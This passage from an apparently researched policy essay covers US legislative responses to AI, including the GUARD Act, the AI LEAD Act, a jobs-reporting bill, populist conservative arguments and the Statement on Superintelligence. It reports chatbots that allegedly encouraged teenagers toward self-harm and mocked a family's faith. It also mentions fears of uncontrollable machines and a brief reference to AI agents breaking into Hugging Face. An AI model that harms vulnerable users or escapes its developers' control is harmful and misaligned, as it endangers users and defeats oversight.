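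These were one side's allegations in legal disputes, and no company was there to answer them. Chat logs can show what the software wrote, but not how the boys would have fared without it. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, described chatbot tests that his organisation had run with Stanford Medicine, in which testers posed as teenagers. Meta's chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations containing obvious references to suicide. Because researchers wrote the prompts, this result measures how often the safeguards failed in tests, not how often children come to harm.

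### What the senators asked for

Senators of both parties wanted to make the companies legally responsible. Hawley said he had introduced legislation to let victims and their parents sue, because companies would not change until they faced a jury. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat, compared the task to his long campaign against tobacco companies and announced a liability bill. Blumenthal compared a harmful chatbot to a car with defective brakes. He and Blackburn also promoted their Kids Online Safety Act, which would impose a duty of care on online platforms.

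The Republicans put more weight on parental authority and faith. Hawley asked Doe about her family's churchgoing and displayed a message in which the chatbot mocked Christians over a passage in the Bible. He accused the chatbot of "indoctrinating" her son against his family's beliefs. Britt, who has two teenagers, said anything that taught children to run away from their parents was a red flag. She asked each witness which change would matter most. Garcia wanted age checks to keep under-18s away from chatbots. Raine said that parental controls were the bare minimum and that a 20-year-old needed protection too.

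Klobuchar asked whether any witness thought Congress should stop states from regulating AI, and none did. Nobody at the hearing mentioned superintelligence or loss of control.

### How the companies answered

Hawley had invited several companies and had personally asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone, but none appeared. That morning Sam Altman of OpenAI published an essay on teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy. Hawley held it up and dismissed it as another promise to do better. Meta had said it would revise leaked internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Blackburn read out an earlier reply from an unnamed Meta spokesman, saying the use described in press reports was so manufactured that it was "hypothetical".

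Only the companies' critics described the companies' legal defences to the senators. Garcia said Character.AI's lawyers had claimed First Amendment protection, an argument the court had so far rejected, and had withheld her son's last messages as trade secrets. Blumenthal said companies also called a chatbot a service, which would exempt it from laws on defective products.

A year later, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology firms were trying to shape state chatbot laws to exempt some of their main products.

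### The GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October, with bereaved parents at his side, as described in Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The Judiciary Committee later rewrote it. The amended text, in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), contains three main rules:

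- Anyone offering an AI companion to the public must verify that each user is an adult and shut out minors. Asking for a date of birth is not enough.
- Every chatbot must disclose at the start of a conversation that it is not human, and none may pose as a licensed professional.
- It becomes a crime to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to suicide, self-harm or violence.

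Each offence or violation would carry a penalty of up to $250,000, raised from $100,000 in the original version. The US Attorney General would enforce the law, and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop violations. The bill gives families no right to sue. It leaves in force any state law that protects users at least as well.

The hardest question is what counts as a companion. Under the amended definition, a chatbot qualifies if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also shows lasting affection, responds to a user's emotional disclosures, or presents itself as a character or sentient being. Character.AI's role-playing bots plainly fit. ChatGPT is sold as a general assistant, but the conversations Raine described would arguably fit too. A product that one teenager uses for homework could then be an illegal companion for another, so a cautious company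 might check every user's age or make its chatbot less emotionally responsive.

Adults also have to prove their age to use a companion chatbot. The original bill required this for every chatbot, but the committee limited the requirement to companions. It also let companies rely on proof of age already held by a bank, an app store or the maker of a phone's operating system. Companies may collect only the data they need and may not share or sell it. These changes reduce the privacy risk, but someone still has to hold identity records that could be stolen. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties and privacy groups considered the bill's language too broad.

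The sponsors addressed free speech by stating in the bill that protecting children from such companions is a "compelling governmental interest", a phrase from the test courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association had suggested another defence at the hearing. He argued that the harm comes from features that keep children engaged and trick them into thinking they are talking to a human, and that Congress can regulate those features without touching content. The committee also narrowed the crimes. The first version covered chatbots that "encouraged" or "promoted" suicide to anyone, while the amended one covers only soliciting, inducing or coercing minors. The narrower version is easier to defend in court, but it leaves out Raine's 20-year-old.

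The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, objected that the bill's blanket ban would treat a 13-year-old like a 16-year-old, replace parents' judgement with the government's, and leave the patchwork of state laws in place. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also written for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills and recommended transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls instead of a ban. Hawley had already stressed at the hearing that Doe limited her son's screen time and used the parental controls available to her. Her case shows that such controls can fail, but not that a ban would work better, since a ban depends on age checks that a determined teenager may also get around.

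The committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Northwestern University's Medill journalism school gives the vote as 22–0. The bill reached the Senate calendar on 11 May with seven Republican and 13 Democratic sponsors, but there is no record of a floor vote since.

Congress was also considering other child-safety bills by then. The House passed its own package on 29 June, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. Several senators called it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and in August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own.

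### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, the same day as the testing bill. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), an injured person could win a case against a developer by proving any one of four things:

- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- It failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
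- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer released it. Here the developer would be strictly liable, careless or not.

A plaintiff alleging a bad design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. A family might use the argument Raine made in his testimony to the senators, that ChatGPT already shut down conversations on some sensitive political topics, so OpenAI could have made it do the same for self-harm.

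Companies that deploy somebody else's system would be liable mainly if they substantially modified it or deliberately misused it, or if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. The US Attorney General, state attorneys general and individuals could sue in federal court, and individuals could join in class actions. Contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability would be void, which appears to cover the $100 cap Doe described.

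The obvious objection to the bill is the cost of litigation. It defines an AI system so broadly that a simple film-recommendation program could qualify, and the harms it covers include financial loss and damage to reputation. A small developer might have to pay lawyers to defeat even a weak claim. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors replied that innovation and safety are "not mutually exclusive". They argued in the bill that unpredictable liability already hurts small businesses and that a federal framework would give them certainty. But the bill also lets states keep or pass stronger protections, which weakens that argument because companies would still face different rules in different states.

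The law firm Barnes & Thornburg questioned the bill's fairness because it would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. Companies could therefore be held liable for conduct that broke no such federal rule at the time. For families already harmed, this is one of the bill's main attractions. Supporters also saw little new in the bill. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out that product liability and consumer protection laws already cover everything from car brakes to aspirin.

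The bill has made little progress. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as merely introduced at the end of August 2026.

### The jobs bill

On 5 November Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to count the jobs that AI destroys and creates. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would apply to publicly traded companies and federal agencies, and the Labor Department would decide which large private companies to add. Within 30 days of each quarter's end, these employers would report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The department's Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results. The bill sets no penalty for failing to report or reporting falsely.

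In a statement released by Senator Warner's office (2025), Hawley justified the bill by saying that AI was already replacing American workers and that experts projected unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Warner described a more modest aim in a press release quoted by CIO Dive, saying the bill would give "a clear picture" of which jobs were disappearing and where new ones were emerging.

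Companies may not be able to supply that picture. The bill counts layoffs "substantially due" to AI but does not define the phrase. Suppose a firm loses a large customer, installs a chatbot to answer calls and dismisses 60 call-centre staff. It could defensibly report any number of AI layoffs from zero to 60, and might choose a higher number to impress investors or a lower one to avoid public anger. The bill also counts an unfilled vacancy only if somebody held the position in the previous quarter, so companies would not have to report junior jobs they once would have created but no longer do.

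The bill partly addresses this problem. The department would collect figures on hiring and retraining as well as layoffs, and twice a year it would analyse the net effect alongside other data. Even rough numbers could reveal a trend if companies kept their methods constant.

Urwin (2025), in *Is AI Actually Killing Jobs?*, thought the measure could conflict with Trump's pro-AI agenda. The measure would impose no restrictions, but it would produce regular official figures that voters could use to judge Vance's promise that AI would not replace human workers. The Senate referred it to the committee that handles labour, and there is no record of a vote.

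### Comparing the sponsors

| Bill | Republican sponsors | Democratic sponsors | Who would enforce it | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | 7 (May 2026) | 13 | US and state attorneys general | Approved by committee, 22–0 |
| Testing bill (S. 2938) | 2 (2026) | 1 | Energy Department, with fines | Introduced |
| AI LEAD Act | 1 (at introduction) | 1 | US and state attorneys general, private lawsuits | Introduced |
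| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | 1 (at introduction) | 1 | Labor Department, with no penalties | Introduced |

The GUARD Act's Republican sponsors were Hawley, Britt, Blackburn, Mike Lee of Utah, James Lankford of Oklahoma, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. All 12 Republicans on the Judiciary Committee voted for the bill in the 22–0 vote. Eight of them, including Cruz, were not sponsors, so 15 Republican senators in total sponsored the bill or voted for it. Two others led narrower chatbot bills in 2026: John Curtis of Utah, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), and Jon Husted of Ohio, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

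Republicans were therefore more willing to restrict chatbots for children than to require tests of advanced AI. The liability and jobs bills also addressed present harms, but they attracted no more Republicans at introduction than the testing bill did, so the support for protecting children does not show that present harms in general concerned Republicans more than future ones.

The gap has causes besides senators' opinions of the risks. The GUARD Act went to a committee Hawley sits on, and the testing bill went to the one Cruz chairs. Hawley's office kept recruiting cosponsors for the GUARD Act and announced three more Republicans in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). Parents were in the room when the committee voted on the act, and few senators would want to vote no in front of them.

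Sponsoring the GUARD Act does not make a senator a dissenter. Of its seven Republican sponsors, only Hawley and Blackburn had been prominent opponents of the moratorium. Woolf notes that Melania Trump endorsed another protection against AI abuse, the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against sexual deepfakes made without consent. A Republican could support age limits on companion chatbots and still want American companies to build more powerful models as fast as they could. Only the GUARD Act's clause preserving stronger state laws conflicted with the White House's position.

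Republicans divided more sharply over lawsuits. In March 2026, after a Los Angeles court found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive, Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant", while Representative Kat Cammack of Florida played it down. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* described a party split between holding platforms liable and relying on transparency and parental controls. On 30 September Cruz blocked a Blackburn bill that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Five months earlier he had joined the unanimous committee vote for the GUARD Act, which leaves enforcement to the government.

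## What populist conservatives warned about

On 4 September 2025 Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference, a yearly gathering of nationalist conservatives in Washington, that companies should report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. He also wanted the government to inspect frontier AI systems, courts to hear claims against AI companies, and Congress to think seriously about age checks for chatbots. Within nine weeks he had introduced bills on all four subjects. But much of the speech was about Gilgamesh, the mythical king who searched for a plant that would restore his youth, and about the technology executives whom Hawley regards as his successors.

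Hawley said money alone could not explain their enthusiasm for AI. He traced it to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He quoted the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley focused on the words "a few of us", arguing that a movement to escape ordinary human limits would have no use for ordinary people. He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

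Bannon and several conservative ministers said similar things that year. The populists and their religious allies made five arguments, often together: AI takes away people's work, gives a few companies too much power, harms children, usurps a place that belongs to God or man, and may escape human control. These arguments are independent of one another and support different laws.

### Work and dignity

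The argument about work starts from the premises that AI will soon do a great many jobs more cheaply than people, and that people need work itself as well as pay. Hawley concluded that the country must guarantee meaningful work to every able-bodied American and that most jobs "should be reserved for humans". He said only people should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatments or act as legal agents. In his view, a man without work is not free, because he cannot support a family or be independent. A monthly government cheque, however generous, would not meet this objection.

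Hawley based his forecast of job losses largely on industry predictions, citing one chief executive who said that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could be gone within five years. He also said that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", but gave no evidence that it would happen so fast. Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, took a similar position in 2018, when he told the commentator Ben Shapiro that he would stop companies from using driverless trucks. Hawley's jobs bill is much more modest than that and does not reserve jobs for anyone.

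Bannon worried most about people in their twenties, telling Mitchell that AI was keeping them out of administrative, managerial and junior technical work. According to the same article, Joe Allen, who covers AI on Bannon's *War Room*, thought in January 2026 that AI could not yet take Americans' jobs but would cause drastic job losses if companies kept making it more capable and less prone to error.

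Pope Leo XIV also addressed the moral side of the argument in a 2026 encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. PBS quoted him as writing that higher profits "cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs". In an interview with PBS, Christopher Hale contrasted this with the Paris speech by Vance, who is Catholic.

### Power in a few hands

Hawley described every major digital product of the past twenty years as a transfer of power "from us to them". He said smartphones and social media had given a few companies control over information and speech, and that AI would add control over work. He wanted Congress to give people property rights in their data and to repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. He also predicted a caste system in which genetically modified people would rule everyone else, a warning more about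 biotechnology than AI.

In an interview of 3 October 2025 (Becker, *Steve Bannon*), Bannon proposed a stronger remedy, calling for the government to break up the technology monopolies. He described his movement as "neo-Brandeisian", after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who opposed large concentrations of private power. He said America's elites had copied the Chinese Communist Party's model of combining private power with state power. He also accused technology leaders of not believing in the nation state.

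In the same interview Bannon called the rise in AI shares a fantasy and a bubble as bad as Pets.com, an online pet shop that failed in 2000. That is in tension with his warning of an "AI jobs apocalypse", since a worthless technology would not put many people out of work. But the two claims could both be partly right, because the internet changed the economy even though the dot-com bubble burst.

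A month later, on *War Room*, Steve Bannon said the founders were "completely and totally incompetent" outside a very narrow area of technology and that he would not trust them to do anything, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"*. If he is right, they need supervision even if they mean well.

This complaint about power would still apply if engineers solved every technical safety problem, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give its owners more power than an unreliable one. Populists who care mainly about the concentration of power therefore have little reason to be reassured by better testing, and some reason to ask who controls the system.

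Events on the day of Hawley's speech showed how close those owners had become to the president. *The right's looming war over AI*, an essay in the Christian magazine WORLD, discusses the speech alongside an event later that day at which Mark Zuckerberg, until recently a pariah on the right, sat next to Trump. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) lists the attack on the tech right first. According to the article, speakers at earlier conferences had mostly discussed technology in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture.

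### Children and families

Populists agreed most easily about children. Children cannot judge what a chatbot is or what it is designed to do, companies profit by holding their attention, and parents cannot watch every conversation. Hawley concluded that protecting children should be the "lodestar" of AI rules, and the GUARD Act followed from this.

Family-policy conservatives had a broader concern about who gets to decide. Michael Toscano, who directs the technology initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, told Mitchell that the industry treats AI as fragile and in need of protection, when the fragile things are family life and the well-being of children. He proposed a working group across federal agencies on technology and the family, and a council that would put Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, in conversation with religious Americans. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation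 thought the underlying dispute was about human nature, because people who think human beings are wholly material and "ultimately programmable" will have a different idea of a good life from people who believe in souls.

In September 2025, Carlson interviewed Sam Altman and pressed him to say whose moral views ChatGPT followed. Jeff Grenell, a pastor who trains other pastors, told Woolf that he lets students use AI to outline a sermon but not to write the manuscript, because students who do that short-change the congregation.

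None of these requests would slow AI development much. Toscano asked for a voice in policy, and the White House could have given him one without changing its plans for data centres or exports. An official told Mitchell that the administration already had programmes to teach children to use AI responsibly, such as the Presidential AI Challenge.

### A place that belongs to God or man

The religious argument is the most fundamental, because it would apply even if AI made everyone richer and never disobeyed. The argument is that God made human beings in his image and gave them a special place in creation, and that building a mind greater than theirs is an attempt to take that place away, so nobody should build one.

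Allen holds this view most firmly. He told Woolf that he considered the project "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon", because it aimed first to copy the human mind and then to create something greater, "a de facto God". He thought this should disturb even a committed atheist. His 500-page book *Dark Aeon* (Allen, 2023) has a foreword by Bannon and was published under the War Room Books imprint. Its publisher advertised it as a history of scientism (excessive faith in science) that runs from vaccine mandates to the "cyborg billionaires" of Silicon Valley, so Allen sees AI as one part of that history.

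Allen is also suspicious of the people who promise to make AI safe. On his website, joebot.xyz, he mocked the excitement over *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027. Allen described Aschenbrenner's hope of aligning such systems with human interests as steering a "godlike AI", and joked that "superalignment" probably pays better than alignment. Aligning these systems would not satisfy someone who objects to building them at all.

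Hawley and Bannon made a different religious argument. They worried about people who want to become gods and said little about machines becoming one. Hawley said that we are "creatures, not deities", and that Americans allow no class of men to rule over them because there is only one God. Bannon told Becker that technology leaders were all looking for eternal life, which he called "an exact mockery of God". He imagined parents enhancing their children to get them into Harvard, while families who refused on religious grounds fell behind. A ban on superintelligence would not address most of these concerns.

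The Vatican had offered another version of this warning in January 2025, which Perrigo recounts in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. It warned that substituting a man-made object for God is idolatry, and that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seem to. A law can hardly stop people from worshipping an idol. Allen drew a similar conclusion about politics. He wanted states to "throw sand in the gears" of the companies, but told Mitchell that the outcome would depend on what Americans were willing to accept in their lives.

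### Losing control

The fifth argument, which AI safety researchers make, is that companies should not build machines smarter than people until they know how to control them. Otherwise, the machines may act against everyone's wishes, including those of their owners.

In a letter to Trump dated 21 May 2025, conservative ministers asked for powerful tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not for "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) reproduces the letter. According to Fox News, it initially had 18 signatories, led by Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Samuel Rodriguez of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, also signed. Moore had advised Trump's first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at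 his first inauguration.

They told Trump that Divine Providence had made him the leader who would guide AI, and that America had to win the race: "There is no alternative." They asked only for an advisory council with ethicists and people of faith among its members. Perrigo reported that representatives of the Future of Life Institute had shared the letter with journalists. The institute may have influenced the wording, but Moore evidently stood by the sentence about uncontrollable machines, since he repeated it almost word for word in October.

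The politicians put much less emphasis on this argument. Greene had mentioned Skynet in her posts against the moratorium, but only to defend the states' right to make laws. In his speech, Hawley called for the government to inspect frontier systems so that the public could understand what "the tech titans plan to build and deploy", but he did not warn that AI might escape control. His office left the inspection proposal out of the highlights it published four days later in *ICYMI* (2025), which cover ordinary people, jobs, power and children. His testing bill later that month addressed the risk of losing control of AI much more directly.

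Bannon told Becker that AI was "literally out of control". He said three or four companies were driving towards artificial general intelligence "with no controls at all", so his complaint was at least partly about the lack of rules.

| Speaker or text | Work | Power | Children | Usurpation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's conference speech | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by people who want to be gods | No |
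| Bannon's interview with Becker | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Yes, by people seeking eternal life | Ambiguous |
| Allen's remarks to Woolf and Mitchell | If AI improves | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the machine | No |
| The ministers' letter | Yes | No | No | Raised as a question | Yes |

By May 2026 Bannon was asking for stronger safeguards than Hawley's bill contains. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported a letter in which he and more than 60 other Trump allies called for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter, and Brendan Steinhauser and the activist Amy Kremer also signed it. The dangers they named were help with designing bioweapons, break-ins at critical infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets. All of these could come from people misusing an obedient system, so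 the signatories' case for one of the strictest remedies on offer did not rely on the idea that AI might turn on its makers.

Some critics of the industry reject that idea outright, as the investor Roger McNamee did when he spoke to Woolf. More of the populists did not mention it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears.

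### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence gave conservatives who shared these concerns an easy way to say so. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble is stricter, describing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks.

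Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and their names appeared near the top of the list, beside those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Moore also signed, as did Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, and Mark Beall, who had testified to the House China committee in June. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time the Future of Life Institute sent that month's newsletter.

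Kim and Moore both said they were worried about machines that people could not control. Bannon's and Beck's reasons are less clear. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reports that neither immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. The preamble lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity alongside human extinction, and the demand for public consent would apply even to a machine that scientists considered safe. Someone who cared only about jobs, or about blasphemy, could sign sincerely. Bannon's signature shows that he opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, but not which of the five arguments persuaded him.

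The names that the institute publicised include no Republican then serving in Congress, and neither Hawley nor Greene is among them. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, signed and explained his reasons. Nobody has published a list of whom the organisers approached, so some Republicans may never have been asked. But the statement was famous within days, and a member of Congress who wanted to support it could have done so, risking only the displeasure of the White House and the industry.

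The new statement was meant to make it widely known that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by thezvi, who signed it, the statement does not call for a pause in current work or an end to building ordinary AI, and it endorses no particular law. The institute's better-known letter of March 2023 had called for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4.

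Dean Ball, who had helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, thought this vagueness was the problem. He argued that any real version of the ban would need worldwide enforcement, and that a global body strong enough to provide it could be worse than the danger the ban was meant to prevent. He also doubted that research could continue if developers first had to prove their systems safe. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

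Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. He was right, since a secret training run in another country would be much harder to find than a factory full of children. But Krishnan had weakened his own objection by saying he did not expect even human-level AI soon. If he was right, as thezvi pointed out, a ban on superintelligence would hardly affect the industry for years.

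### The case for going faster

Vance gave the tech right's reply on jobs in terms that populists could accept. At a conference hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in March 2025, he described himself as a member of both the technologist and populist tribes. He said people had once feared that cash machines would replace bank tellers, but the machines made tellers more productive, and more people now worked in customer service in finance than before. He argued that cheap labour, from foreign factories and from immigration, had hurt American workers because it spared companies from investing in better tools. On this view, a country that controls its borders and adopts AI quickly will have higher output and wages.

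The Lexington Institute's *MAGA Country Thriving From Tech AI Investments, But Risks Abound*, which summarises an article by Paul Steidler, says the regions that support Trump are particularly well placed to benefit from AI. Adam Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium, complained in the R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI* of a growing group of conservatives who are "fundamentally suspicious of the benefits of technological innovation". The newsletter Faster, Please! mocked Hawley for treating the AI revolution as mostly a transhumanist plot.

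Thierer's description fits Allen better than Hawley, who said in his speech that AI could make workers more productive and multiply their labour. At a gala for the think tank American Compass in 2026, Hawley promised to bend the technology "toward the welfare of the nation", according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*. He and Vance describe almost the same future, but Vance expects the market to produce it, while Hawley thinks companies will replace people unless the law stops them.

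The cash machine is good evidence against the assumption that automation always destroys more work than it creates. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a cash machine could not learn the teller's new job, whereas AI might. Hawley made this point when he asked what would replace the lost jobs and sarcastically suggested sweeping floors at a data centre. Neither side had much of an answer to the other's main concern. Higher average wages do not satisfy a worker who wants his old trade back, and Hawley did not say how his ban on driverless trucks would affect the price of goods carried by truck.

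Vance was franker than most of his colleagues about the difficulty China posed. In May 2025, Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether America could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know. He worried that China would carry on and that Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese AI. Sacks warned that regulation would threaten the American lead. Trump was still emphasizing the race for AI in September 2026, when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (NPR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, 2026).

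Bannon replied by questioning whether the companies believed that the race with China would decide the century. He told Becker that China had "outplayed" them over TikTok, and complained to Mitchell that they wanted to sell Beijing "the entire ecosystem" of AI. If the race really is that important, it is strange to supply the other side with chips. Officials who favoured the sales answered that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Bannon's charge may be fair, but the companies' insincerity would not make China any more likely to stop, and the ministers accepted that the race had to be won.

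Sacks also denied that control was slipping away. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong, because no company's model had improved itself so fast that it left the others behind. Several firms had models of similar strength, and he thought competition would keep power dispersed. His argument addressed the populists' fears of both lost control and concentrated power, and it was a reasonable reading of the market in 2025. It was less reassuring a year later, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, because evenly matched companies can still lose control of their systems.

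The reply that should trouble populists most is about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules to keep out competitors. Vance had made this argument in Paris, and in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The mechanism is plausible, since compliance costs burden start-ups most and talk of godlike machines also promotes a large laboratory's product.

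However, a company's warning can be true whatever its motives, and the ministers, Allen and Bannon had no AI lab to protect. In the main fight of 2025, the largest companies opposed these critics by lobbying for the moratorium. A well-drafted law can also exempt small firms, as Hawley's testing bill tries to do with its computing threshold.

Still, the capture argument shows a tension in Bannon's programme, because he wants the government both to break up the AI giants and to approve every dangerous frontier model before release. The giants would get through an approval system most easily, and officials who license a handful of companies tend to become close to them. Bannon could answer that the public needs protection from whoever owns the laboratories, but he would then have to accept that licensing might make the giants harder to break up.

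### Bannon and Sanders on one stage

On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, following Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont. The Future of Life Institute had organised the event around 33 principles it issued in March, including that humans must remain in charge of AI and that companies should be accountable for it. NPR reported that the speakers also included Hollywood actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, had told the Inquirer in April that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing".

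Sanders and Bannon had the same opponents but wanted opposite things on China. According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), Sanders told AI executives to stop financing campaigns against candidates who wanted guardrails, and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted first to "quarantine" every part of the American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, denying it chips and stopping technology theft, and then to turn to domestic rules.

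Both positions address the problem Vance had raised, that an American pause achieves little if China carries on. A treaty needs China's cooperation, while a quarantine is meant to slow China down without it. Beall had told the China committee in 2025 that the United States might need some of each, but trying to cut China off from American technology would make Beijing less willing to talk.

Sanders also announced that he would introduce a bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to ban the development of superintelligence. It is unclear from the day's reports whether Bannon would support it, although he had signed a statement asking for much the same thing. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, used her speech to promote a milder bill, written with the Republican Jay Obernolte, that would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Roll Call reported that some AI safety advocates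 disliked the Trahan-Obernolte bill because it would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

Allen had predicted such an alliance in January, suggesting to Mitchell that Sanders might join forces with one of two elected Republicans, Marsha Blackburn or Florida governor Ron DeSantis. Curi, NPR and Roll Call name no elected Republican among the speakers in September, and the best-known right-wing speaker was a broadcaster.

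## The second attempt to override state laws and the December 2025 executive order

The 99–1 vote in July 2025 removed the moratorium from only one bill, and supporters of preemption soon resumed their efforts. By the end of the year, they had tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws. Trump had not commented publicly on the moratorium, but in November he called for a single federal standard, so Republicans who still objected had to contradict him.

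### Cruz's regulatory sandbox

Ted Cruz returned to the subject on 10 September with a five-pillar framework for AI legislation. One pillar was to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cruz Unveils First AI Bill in 5 Pillar Framework*, but the bill he introduced that day, the SANDBOX Act, dealt only with federal rules. It would let companies ask the government to waive or modify regulations that impeded an AI product. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Britain started one for finance in 2016, and Utah opened one to every industry in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*.

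*US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) describes how companies could obtain waivers from federal rules under the act. If a health rule required a doctor to approve each change in a patient's drug dose, for instance, a company that wanted to sell software to adjust doses could apply for a waiver to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, run by Michael Kratsios. The company would list the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweighed them. The health agency would then have 90 days to respond. If it neither decided nor asked for more time, Kratsios's office could presume that it had no objection. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, for a total of ten years. The company would have to report incidents, and an injured patient could still sue.

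The bill is also meant to change the rules themselves in the longer term. Each year the office would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the White House office could override the heads of the agencies responsible for a rule, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). The 90-day limit lends this objection some support, because an agency short of experts could lose a safety rule by missing a deadline. Cruz replied that a sandbox was "not a free pass", since companies would remain liable for harm. Kratsios told him at a hearing that day that he would support the approach.

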